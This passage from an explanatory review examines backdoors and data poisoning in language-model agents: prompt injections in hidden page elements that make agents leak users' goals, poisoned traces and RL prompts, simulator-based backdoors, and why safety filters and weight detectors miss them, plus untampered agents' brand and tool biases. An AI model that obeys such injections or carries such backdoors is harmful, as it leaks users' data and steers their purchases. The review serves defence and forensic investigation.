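Chen and colleagues considered two filters for removing the poisoned examples before training. Both use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. One filter discards the least predictable examples, on the assumption that a trigger makes text less predictable. Here the poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones because they repeated some of their text, so the filter would have discarded clean examples first. The poisoned examples had an average perplexity of 1.93 under Llama3, compared with 2.96 for the clean ones, and their average was also lower under the other two models.

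The other filter looks for words whose removal makes a text much more predictable. Removing the marker only lowered the average from 1.93 to 1.90, too little for the filter to detect it.

These figures rule out only two particular filters. A developer might do better by also inspecting examples that are unusually *easy* to predict. The quality check that Yan and colleagues used also looks promising, since every poisoned example here answers a different question from the one that opens the request, and a reader would notice that quickly.

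Repairing the model after training was only partly effective. The researchers mixed the tampered weights with those of the original model from before fine-tuning, then trained the result on clean data. On Llama3, the phishing attack stopped working altogether, but the advertising attack still succeeded half the time. On Qwen2 and Mistral, the advertising attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. This repair also requires a clean earlier copy of the model.

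### Why the injection defence would get the blame

Suppose a company's assistant reads a web page and gives a customer a phishing link. An investigator opens the page and finds an instruction to output exactly that link. The model was trained to resist prompt injection but obeyed anyway, so the investigator would naturally conclude that the defence failed, and would find no evidence against this on the page.

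OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes it as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and the phishing incident fits that description. Data and model poisoning is a separate entry on the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The incident belongs under both entries, but only the injection is visible.

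If the investigator deletes the injected instruction, the phishing link disappears, which would seem to confirm the mistaken conclusion that the model's defence was simply weak. Deleting only the marker would be more revealing. The model would then almost certainly ignore the hostile instruction still on the page, which is hard to explain by a weak defence alone.

How crude the obeyed instruction was is also a clue. After SecAlign, the tampered models obeyed a marked phishing instruction about 98% of the time and an ordinary one at most 0.4% of the time, a ratio of roughly 245 to 1. If an investigator initially thinks that one model in a thousand has this backdoor, seeing a model obey one plain instruction should raise the estimate to about 20%. If the page had instead contained optimised text of the kind that beats SecAlign 8% of the time, the estimate would rise to only about 1%. This calculation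 requires a measurement of how often the model obeys plain injections, preferably taken from a clean copy.

Other tampering would be even harder to notice. Poisoned data can make a model more likely to obey one particular injection, or injections in general. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) did the latter, with no fixed marker, in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*. On Llama 3 8B, adding 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones raised the average success score of injections from 0.37 to 0.70, where 1 would mean that every attack worked. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. A backdoor detector flagged 98% of one common style of injection on the tampered model, but it also flagged 81% on the original Llama, so it was mostly detecting the injections and was little help in telling whether anyone had tampered with the model.

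### What a reader of the page would catch

In one of the paper's examples, a passage about museums in Warsaw ends with an order to output a phishing address. A person who read the page would see at once that something was wrong. A filter that strips instructions out of content might also catch the order, and it would work whether or not the model had a backdoor, because the model would never receive the order. The user has a warning too, because in tests without defences the tampered models answered the user's own question in fewer than 1% of triggered cases. The Adidas agent, by contrast, usually returned a pair of shoes.

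The attacker also has to control both the training data and the page. The page's author is a lead for investigators, which an honest Adidas retailer would not be, and they can usually tell from the instruction who stands to gain. The tests by Chen and colleagues were also simpler than an agent's work, because the model read one passage and wrote one answer without calling tools or buying anything.

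A trigger that is a plain fact or a badge would be harder to defend against. Suppose the weights already contain the preference for Brand K, as they contained the slant against Biden, and a "free returns" badge sets it off. The page then has no instruction for a filter to strip. SecAlign's training can't be applied either, because it needs an injected instruction to construct the wrong answer $y_l$, and buying a decent kettle from Brand K looks like an answer to the user's request. The developer could hide the badge from the agent, but the customer may well want to know about free returns.

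## Training on contaminated web pages, tools and simulators

In the experiments on Adidas and on phishing links, the researchers wrote the poisoned examples and added them to the training data themselves. An outside attacker may not need that much access. Developers now train many agents on records of other agents using websites and tools, so a hostile web page can end up in the training data even if its author has no contact with the developer. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a page could give a new agent a lasting habit.

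To save money, developers have a large "teacher" model attempt tasks instead of paying people to demonstrate them, and they record what the model reads and does at each step. They then train a smaller, cheaper "student" model on these records, called traces.

### Three attackers

Boisvert and colleagues considered three attackers with different kinds of access. A data supplier can provide traces in which a malicious action follows a harmless-looking trigger. ServiceNow's plain-language account of the research, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, gives the example of someone who contributes to an open-source dataset that developers trust. A model supplier can publish weights that already contain the backdoor and wait for developers to fine-tune them. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also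 warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. The third attacker controls only a web page or tool that the teacher will use.

All three need to know how the agent receives its pages and which actions it can take, because a trace with an unsupported action would only teach the student model to issue invalid commands. The formats for pages and actions are often public.

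The researchers used two standard test environments. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated shop by calling tools. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on simulated websites. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent the attacker's server the user's personal details or a description of what the user was trying to do.

### From a hostile page to a student's habit

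In the web experiment, the attacker adds a hidden element to a page. Human visitors can't see it, but the agent can because it reads a text version of the page. The element contains a notice that AI agents must register their goal at an outside address before they can use the site. The teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, explores the site, follows the notice by sending its goal to that address, and then carries on. This is an ordinary prompt injection, but the harm can spread beyond this one run because the teacher's actions are recorded for training.

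But the developer recorded the teacher's actions. Every four steps, a second copy of the model read a summary of them and wrote down the goal the teacher seemed to be pursuing. Another copy scored how well the trace fit that goal, and the developer kept only traces with high scores. Poisoned traces therefore had to pass two checks, and 1,242 did, making up about 2.3% of the 54,000 training examples.

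The developer then fine-tunes the student, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the teacher's actions. Each poisoned example pairs a page containing the notice with a call to the attacker's address, without marking the call as a mistake. Training on these examples makes the student more likely to make that call when it reads a similar page. When the researchers later showed the trained student the same notice, it leaked the user's goal in about 92% of tests.

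The tool experiment worked the same way, except that the attacker controlled one tool's output. The tool looked like a compliance logger, and its output contained an instruction to pass on the customer's details. This output contaminated 200 of about 4,000 traces.

By this stage the attacker can take down the original page. A site owner who finds and deletes the notice protects future visitors, but not a student that has already learned from it.

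### About a hundred examples

The data supplier's attack shows most clearly how much poisoned data a student model needs, because the researchers could set the amount exactly. With 100 poisoned traces, 2.5% of the training data, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters leaked data in 97% of tool tasks that contained the trigger. With 80 traces it leaked in only 1%, and with 40 it never did. The exact threshold may not mean much, since Muhamed and colleagues found that one small set of poisoned examples can work far better than another of the same size. In the web setting, 225 poisoned examples out of 45,000 were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the success of another tool-calling backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which suggests that developers can't rely on adding clean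 data to weaken the attack.

The triggers in these tests were a routine privacy notice in a customer's record and a passage about accessible web design. Neither told the agent to do anything. They are closer to the free-returns badge than anything in the Adidas or BadAgent experiments, because they have nothing to do with what the agent then does. An investigator who found the passage on a page would have no reason to suspect it. (The researchers did put it in an invisible element, which might look odd, but a visible passage would reach the agent as text in the same way.)

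Ordinary language also worked much better than gibberish. When the attacker supplied 5% of the web examples, a 100-token passage of ordinary language (tokens are words or pieces of words) triggered the leak in 98.2% of tests, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random string's success to 59%, but the agent's success at its real tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap between file paths and a rare string. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues' meaningless marker worked almost every time with a similar number of poisoned examples. It was much shorter and always came with an instruction, which may have made it easier to learn. Either way, a search of training data for strange strings could easily miss the more effective triggers.

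The larger models leaked more often than the smallest. With 200 poisoned traces, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked in about 99.7% of tool tasks, while one with 3 billion leaked in 47%. The agents learned to leak on shop tasks, but the 7-billion-parameter model also leaked in 82% of triggered tests on airline tasks, which were not part of the poisoned training. The smallest model leaked in 1% of those tests.

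### Clean training afterwards

Boisvert and colleagues tested the model supplier's attack by further training poisoned agents on clean data. The tool agents leaked in more than 90% of triggered tests even after thousands of clean examples. The web agents still leaked every time, although their clean training used the original dataset with the poisoned examples removed.

The web result is more convincing than the tool result. In the tool experiment, only 70 of the clean examples came from customer service, and the rest were general tool-calling exercises. The clean training also used a tenth of the learning rate of the poisoned training, so it changed the weights in smaller steps. A variant that trained a small set of added weights at the original learning rate did no better, though it used at most 1,000 examples. Both poisoned agents also started with very strong backdoors, because poisoned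 examples made up half of the tool agent's training data and a quarter of the web agent's. A backdoor from 100 examples might be easier to remove, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Filters, judges and a weight-based detector

A careful developer would screen the traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried four models built to flag unsafe content. Each table cell gives the share of poisoned examples the model caught, then the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

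| Filter | Web, supplied traces | Web, contaminated pages | Tools, supplied traces | Tools, contaminated tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

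The filters were nearly useless on supplied traces. The contaminated traces should have been easier to catch because they contain an open instruction to AI agents. AprielGuard did catch most of them on the web, but two of the other filters caught none. The researchers think the injected text also worked on the filters, since the filters are language models too.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that even the best filter would leave enough poisoned data to do damage. AprielGuard would let through about 380 of the 1,242 web examples, more than the 225 that first had an effect. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the effect had only just appeared at 225, and that figure comes from a different trigger and model. For the tool data, they count 158 poisoned traces left after filtering with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, well above the 100 that produced the 97% result. But this filter often flagged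 the wrong step in a poisoned trace, usually a step with a credit card number, and they count those traces as missed. A developer who discarded every flagged trace would remove more of the poisoned data, along with about half of the clean data.

Checking actions while the agent runs was no more reliable. On web tasks, GPT-5 mini flagged every malicious action and no harmless ones, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29% of the malicious actions. In customer service, GPT-5 mini caught none of the attacks and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. A shop's agent has good reasons to send customer details to other systems, so a judge has to understand the whole conversation to know which transfers are wrong.

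The researchers also tried Watch the Weights, a detector that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It finds the main directions of change, then flags any input on which the model's activity along those directions falls outside a normal range. The detector flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tool tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so an alarm provided almost no information. Boisvert and colleagues blame the examples they used to set the normal range, which differed from the real tasks. If they are right, the method might work with better examples, but a company that has just downloaded a model may not have any.

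### Is this simply prompt injection?

Boisvert and colleagues raise an objection to their own contaminated-page experiment. The trained student leaked data after reading a notice that told it to, but untampered agents do that too. If the notice would have worked on the student without the contaminated training, the training added nothing to the attack.

To find out, the researchers gave the same text to the student models before fine-tuning.

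| Setting | Leaked before fine-tuning | Leaked after fine-tuning on contaminated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 17% | 100% |
| Web (Llama 3.1 8B) | 41% | 92% |

The page was the same and the weights were different, so the rise must come from the training. An attack that worked some of the time now works almost always. The comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible. Fine-tuning on thousands of traces changes a student in many ways, and only a few per cent of those traces contained the injection. Let $P_{\text{start}}$ be the leak rate before fine-tuning, $P_{\text{poisoned}}$ the rate after fine-tuning on contaminated traces, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ the rate after fine-tuning on clean ones. Then

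$$P_{\text{poisoned}} - P_{\text{start}} = (P_{\text{poisoned}} - P_{\text{clean}}) + (P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{start}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the contamination and the second is the effect of ordinary agent training. The researchers measured only their sum, which is 83 percentage points for tools and 51 for the web. The paper gives no value for $P_{\text{clean}}$, although the researchers trained a clean student on the tool tasks. They measured how many tasks it completed (41.7%, compared with 43.8% for the contaminated student) but report no test of it on the injected text.

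Training on clean traces could plausibly have raised the leak rate by itself. Before fine-tuning, the web model completed only 0.6% of its tasks, so in some runs it may have tried to obey the notice but failed to write a valid command. Clean training would teach it to write valid commands, and it would then obey more injections simply because it was more competent. Clean training might also lower the leak rate, since it shows the model thousands of examples of an agent carrying out the user's task.

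There is good indirect evidence that contamination explains most of the rise, at least for tools. In the data supplier's attack, the trigger was a privacy notice that contained no instruction, so the model could not have leaked data by following one. Training on 100 contaminated examples still produced leaks in 97% of tests. If 100 examples can make a model leak when it otherwise wouldn't, 200 can probably make a model that leaks occasionally do so reliably.

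It is harder to tell whether the student now has a backdoor. In the formal description of the attack, the hostile page contains a harmless trigger and a separate injected instruction that fools the teacher. After training, the trigger alone might be enough to set off the student, so the attacker could delete the instruction and leave a page with nothing incriminating on it. Investigators are most likely to blame an innocent page for this kind of tampering. In the experiments, though, the injected text itself served as the trigger, and the students saw all of it in every test. The hidden text on the web pages ended with the passage about accessible design that worked as a trigger in the data supplier's attack. Showing the trained student only this passage would have answered the question, but the paper reports no such test.

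The student may also have learned to obey injected instructions in general. The researchers conclude that contamination makes models "more vulnerable to prompt injection", but they tested only one injected text in each setting. A student that obeys injections in general would resemble the models of Shao and colleagues and fail a standard test of resistance to injection, while one that obeys only this notice would pass. The two problems need different repairs, and testing a few rewordings of the notice would help to tell them apart.

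Suppose a company's agent leaks a customer's details and an investigator finds the notice on the page. Deleting the notice would stop most of the leaks, whichever model the agent uses. Running the original model on the same page is more informative, but one run of each model proves little, because the original also leaks 17% of the time as a tool agent and 41% as a web agent. In ten runs of each, the investigator would expect about ten leaks from the company's model and two from the original for tool agents, which is a clear difference. For web agents, the counts would be about nine and four, which could be chance. Even a clear difference could come from ordinary agent training. To rule that out, the investigator would also need a cleanly trained student to compare with the company's model on pages with and without the notice.

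### A leak is not a preference

These agents sent data to a fixed address, and none of them favoured a company. Sending data is easier to notice than a bias, because a firm can block connections to unknown servers and a judge can flag customer details being sent out. An agent that chooses a kettle out of a hidden loyalty still uses the checkout tool normally, so a judge could only spot the problem by comparing the purchase with the kettle the agent would otherwise have bought. The filters and judges would therefore probably do worse against an implanted loyalty than they did here, where several caught almost nothing.

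A teacher might pass a preference to a student less reliably than it passes on a leak. In the web pipeline, a model writes the goal of each trace after seeing what the teacher did. If a hostile page leads the teacher to buy from Brand K, that model may write "buy a Brand K kettle" as the goal. The student then learns only to follow a request for Brand K, which is harmless. The student learns the preference only if the goal is vaguer, such as "buy a kettle". A developer who assigns the goals in advance loses this accidental protection.

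A teacher model that already favors Brand K without any attack will also pass on that preference, so traces skewed toward Brand K are evidence of an attack only if they also contain something like the injected notice.

### Practice with rewards

Boisvert and colleagues trained their agents only to copy traces. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The researchers doubt that this would remove a backdoor, because a poisoned agent still completes its tasks and earns its rewards. Results from Hu and colleagues support this view. The last stage of their clean training was reinforcement learning, and it did not weaken the file-path backdoor in their largest model.

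Reinforcement learning can also create a backdoor. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a simple program checks the model's answer to a mathematics, science or programming problem. Their attacker can add prompts to the training set but can't alter the checker. Each poisoned prompt combines a normal problem with a harmful request and the trigger, and is written so that a model that refuses the request also fails to answer the problem. The checker therefore rewards compliance, even though it checks only the answer to the problem.

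The usual training method has the model attempt each prompt several times and compares the attempts. Attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose the model complies and solves the problem in two of eight attempts, earning a reward of 1 each time, and refuses in the other six, earning 0. The mean is 0.25, and each compliant attempt scores about 1.7 while each refusal scores about −0.6. The model then complies a little more often, and the process repeats. If all eight attempts were refusals, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. The attack therefore depends on the model doing the forbidden thing now and then by chance.

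Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 prompts. Across five models and three kinds of problem, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to 61% to 76% of requests with the trigger. Models trained the same way without the poisoned prompts did so for 11% to 26%. This comparison, which the contaminated-page experiment lacked, shows that ordinary training did not cause the higher rate. The models' accuracy on real problems barely changed.

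The backdoor removes refusals and does not favour anyone, and its trigger is in the prompt instead of a page. Still, a preference might be easier to teach this way. A shopping agent already buys Brand K some of the time, so training would have something to reinforce from the start. Whoever writes the practice tasks also influences which purchases count as correct, even if nobody has tampered with the checking program.

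*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) examined services that run reinforcement learning for paying customers. The customer supplies the tasks and rewards, while the provider runs the model and updates its weights. Huang and colleagues removed a model's safety training this way for as little as $20. The damage was general and needed no trigger. Their defence sends obviously harmful answers to the customer's reward function and checks whether it scores them highly. A provider worried about hidden loyalties could test the reward function with pairs of purchases that differ only in brand, but this test would miss a bias that appears only with the trigger.

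### A dishonest simulator

An attacker may not need any access to the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a simulator, the software world in which an agent practises. The attacker controls what the agent observes and what happens after it acts. The developer calculates the rewards separately, and the attacker can neither see nor change them.

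The method, called Daze, relies on the fact that acting at random is nearly always a bad strategy. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For any situation, the best action is at least as good as the average of all possible actions:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{random}}\left[Q(s,a')\right]$$

The simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, the simulator carries on as if the trigger had never appeared. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for a while. This lowers the agent's rewards, so it gradually learns to respond to the trigger with the attacker's action. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, as long as random behaviour is never the best strategy in the original task, the best policy in the altered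 simulator performs the task well and takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears.

In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, Daze did as well as or better than older attacks that need access to rewards. A poisoned policy transferred to a real wheeled robot made it accelerate into another robot at a crossing when the trigger appeared. None of the agents was a language model. The method might need changes to work in a simulated shop, because random actions are harder to define for an agent that writes text than for a robot with a few motors.

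An audit of the reward function would not reveal the tampering. But for a while, the simulator carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. In a simulated shop, for example, the agent might click on the fourth listing and get the seventh. A developer who logged both actions might notice the mismatch, but only if they distrusted the simulator enough to check.

### Documents on the open web

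The attacker in the study by Hu and colleagues needs the least access, since publishing documents on the web may be enough. The attack's success depended heavily on how those documents presented the connection between the file paths and the harmful command. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and gave the command, while others were ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that stated the connection as a fact. After all later training, the success rate on the largest model was only 3.2% with the imitation conversations, compared with 92.7% with the prose. The researchers suggest that later training can easily overwrite a pattern of response but does not change a belief about the world.

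This makes filtering harder, because a false statement in a technical note looks like any other sentence, while a fake conversation has a recognisable format. A developer who tested the raw models straight after they learned from the web text would also have found little. The models seldom produced the command until clean training had taught them to act as agents.

The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13% for the smallest model to 52% and then 93% for the largest, which is still tiny compared with commercial models. The access may be easy to get, but at 0.1% of the training text, the attacker needs about half a million documents. The researchers tried as few as 2,500, but only with the weaker rare-string trigger, and the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on just 1.4% of prompts. They also placed the documents directly in the training text, so the experiment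 didn't measure how many would remain after a developer selected which web pages to train on.

Hu and colleagues leave open whether this kind of poisoning can plant behaviour more flexible than a memorised command. An implanted loyalty would need some of that flexibility. The name of Brand K is a fixed string that a model could memorise as easily as a command. But to buy the kettle, the agent also has to find the right listing on a page it has never seen, judge whether it fits the request, and click the correct button.

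## How untampered agents choose among tools, brands and sources

An agent that always buys Brand K's kettle may never have seen a poisoned example. Untampered models have favourites too, and a name, a badge or a place at the top of a list can decide what they pick. Anyone who suspects an implanted loyalty needs to know how strong and how odd these ordinary preferences can be. (The studies below assume that nobody has tampered with the models they test. That is hard to prove, but the same preferences turn up in so many models that tampering is an unlikely explanation for most of them.)

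### Five tools for the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted real tools from an online marketplace into ten groups of five. All the tools in a group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. Each group came with 100 requests that any of its five tools could fulfil. The researchers gave every request to each model five times, rotating the list of tools so that each tool came first once.

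An agent with no preference would pick each tool 20% of the time. To measure how far a model departed from this, the researchers used

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of tools and $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to tool $i$. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to other tools to make the split even. With five tools, it is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if one tool gets everything. The researchers calculated it once for the tools and once for the positions in the list.

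| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If one tool in a group stood out, the model usually picked it wherever it was in the list, and if none did, the model tended to choose by position.

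Five of the seven models, all except GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, largely agreed on which tools to favour. Such agreement is useful to an investigator because if models from five companies all prefer the same weather tool, tampering with one of them is a poor explanation for that preference.

The reasons for a preference were harder to find. The researchers scored each tool on seven features, including its age, the length of its description and how closely the description matched the request. This match was the best predictor, but the seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation in how often a model chose a tool. It is therefore normal for an investigator to be unable to explain why an untampered agent prefers a tool.

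Blankenstein and colleagues also scrambled the description of the most popular tool in each group, which moved about 42% of Gemini's choices to different tools. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in one group and changed almost nothing in another. When they scrambled all the descriptions, Gemini's choices became more lopsided, as if it fell back on some other preference once the text was meaningless.

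### Reading about one provider

The same researchers tested whether training a model on text about a provider makes the model prefer that provider. They used Gemini to write long documents about one language-identification tool from a provider called API-Ninjas. The documents ranged in style from blog posts to troubleshooting guides and repeated the tool's name and description throughout. The researchers then continued training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens of this text, or roughly 2,000 documents.

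| Training on the provider's text | Share of choices going to its tool |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| One third | 12.2% |
| Two thirds | 12.2% |
| All | 12.8% |

Training made the model choose the tool about 20 times as often, but the model had almost never chosen it before and still chose it less often than the 20% expected by chance. Nearly all of the increase came in the first third of training, and more text of the same kind would probably have added little.

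Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that exposure explains only part of a model's preferences. One likely reason is that the documents described the tool without showing an agent choose it over its four rivals. The poisoned examples in the Adidas experiment did show that kind of choice, and 50 of them were enough to reach 78%, though on a different model and task. The model also still saw all five descriptions at test time, so their order and how well each fit the request could still affect its choice. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may also have limited its effect.

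A company could produce a shift like this through ordinary marketing, by publishing enough guides and blog posts for the next model to learn from. An attacker who floods the web with documents, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, uses much the same method for a worse purpose. An investigator can't tell from the selection rate which of them was responsible.

### A parameter name that looks like a trigger

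Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools. They found that tools with the same name often have different parameters, the labelled fields an agent fills in when it calls a tool. For example, the 169 tools named "send_email" had 78 different sets of parameters.

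To find out whether this affects an agent's choice, the researchers gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, lists of two, three or five tools that could all do the job. The tools in a list differed in one respect only: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameters. The researchers then fitted a choice model, which gives the chance of choosing the tool in position $i$ as

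$$\Pr(Y = i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the tool has the more common version of the name or parameters (or the more detailed description) and 0 if it doesn't. $\beta$ is the effect of that version on the agent's choice, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of position $i$. Estimating them together keeps a preference for the top of the list from being mistaken for a preference for a tool.

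Parameters influenced the choice most. Among the effects that were clearly different from zero, the median size of $\beta$ was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. Suppose one tool out of three has the favoured version and position makes no difference. A $\beta$ of 3.82 gives that tool a weight of $e^{3.82} \approx 46$ against 1 for each of the others, so the model chooses it about 96% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 1.48, the model chooses it about 69% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

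In one test, two email tools were identical except that one called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to". With all five models, that tool's share of selections fell to between 1% and 10%. When the researchers used "receiver" instead, the share stayed between 35% and 51%. "Recipient_id" probably suggests an account number, while the user has supplied an email address, and the drop disappeared when both fields had the same written explanation. Someone who saw only the drop might well think a trigger caused it, because a harmless-looking word in the tool metadata had reversed the agent's choice.

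Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters mattered least. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because Blankenstein's group scrambled the parameters' written descriptions, while Li's group changed their names and grouping.

List order could also strongly affect which tool a model chose. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. But list order did not override what the user needed. When the user asked to copy in a second person and only one email tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

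Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a preregistered test on two OpenAI models in which adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its selection rate by about 43 percentage points. Some of those extra choices went to tools whose limits were too low for the task. Blankenstein and colleagues had found little connection between promotional words and popularity, but they counted such words in existing listings, few of which may contain this much praise. No single kind of praise had a reliable effect when Wang tested it in new areas.

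### Preferred shops and journals

Agents also choose items partly by their source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with the same content but different source labels. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision. They chose Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A sensible person would also weigh sources by topic, since a medical journal's name is little guide to the quality of a computer vision paper, but a backdoor triggered by topic could produce similar numbers.

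Other preferences in the study are harder to defend. The researchers gave models news reports on 3,855 events, each covered by one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names but not the articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the bias and sometimes strengthened it.

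Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 agents on live web searches for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated the lists so that both results appeared in the same positions. Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, which is also a general retailer.

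These preferences could leave the user with a worse result. The researchers looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose exactly one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent chose the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks). It did so 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% of the time when the model was neutral about both sites.

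Song and colleagues also showed that the site's name was part of the cause. Hiding names and addresses weakened the preference, and labelling a result with a favoured site's name made it more likely to be chosen in every model and every kind of search. They also created such a preference through preference training, the method SecAlign uses, in which a model is trained on pairs of better and worse answers. When the better answer came from one site more often, the model learned to favour that site. Balancing the pairs across sites reduced an existing preference.

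That last result makes it hard for an investigator to tell an accidental preference from a planted one. As with the translation tools, a developer whose good examples happen to come mostly from one shop will give the model the same preference an attacker could plant by skewing the pairs on purpose.

### One familiar name among ten

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, the most lopsided result in this literature.

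A 100% preference for the real brand is as high as an implanted loyalty could produce, but small product differences were enough to overcome it. In head-to-head tests, an invented brand won half the time once it had an advantage of about 0.075 stars, 1.6 times as many reviews, or a price about 7% lower. When the invented brand was clearly better, the models chose the real one in fewer than 5% of trials, so the brand name acted mainly as a tiebreaker. The paper also reports that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82.4% for ratings, prices and reviews. Those shares depend on how much the researchers chose to vary the products' quality, and brand's share would have been larger if the products had been more alike.

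When the products were otherwise identical, an unknown brand that made a moderate claim citing an invented clinical study won 73% of head-to-head comparisons with the known brand, about the same effect as adding 0.17 stars to its rating. In lists of ten, one rival with such a claim cut the known brand's share from 100% to about 20%, but when all nine rivals made similar claims, its share recovered to 94%. So an untampered agent may return to its favourite brand because of text in listings that it doesn't buy from.

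False claims about an option can also mislead more capable models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, built choices in which the best option was only slightly better than the others, then attached false claims of authority, popularity or a famous brand to one of the worse options. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were among the models that were often swayed by these claims. The test used close choices because strong models can easily ignore such claims when one option is far better.

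### Where a taste in brands comes from

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows why a developer whose model favours a brand may find nothing when searching the training data for that brand.

Parikh asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick. The most common answer changed between the two requests in 26 of the 42 categories, including from Chrome to Firefox and from Delta to Singapore Airlines. Models from every major lab shifted in the same direction, mostly from market leaders to specialists. A slight change in the wording of a request can therefore change which company an untampered model picks, even when the request mentions no brand.

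To see when this taste forms, Parikh used three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy had to choose from the same short list. Learning to answer questions left the choice between the market leader and the specialist roughly where it had been after the first stage. Preference training then raised the specialist's chances by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models. (On the model with the largest rise, a different measure based on sampled answers put the change at the later reinforcement learning stage, so the timing is less certain there.)

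The preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh looked for requests for advice in the 26 categories among 260,000 pairs from one model's training. In three of the pairs, the better answer named the brand that models later picked, and in one pair the worse answer named it. The training also changed choices that had nothing to do with brands. One model chose pesto 5% of the time when asked to pick a sauce before any of the later training, and 67% of the time after preference training.

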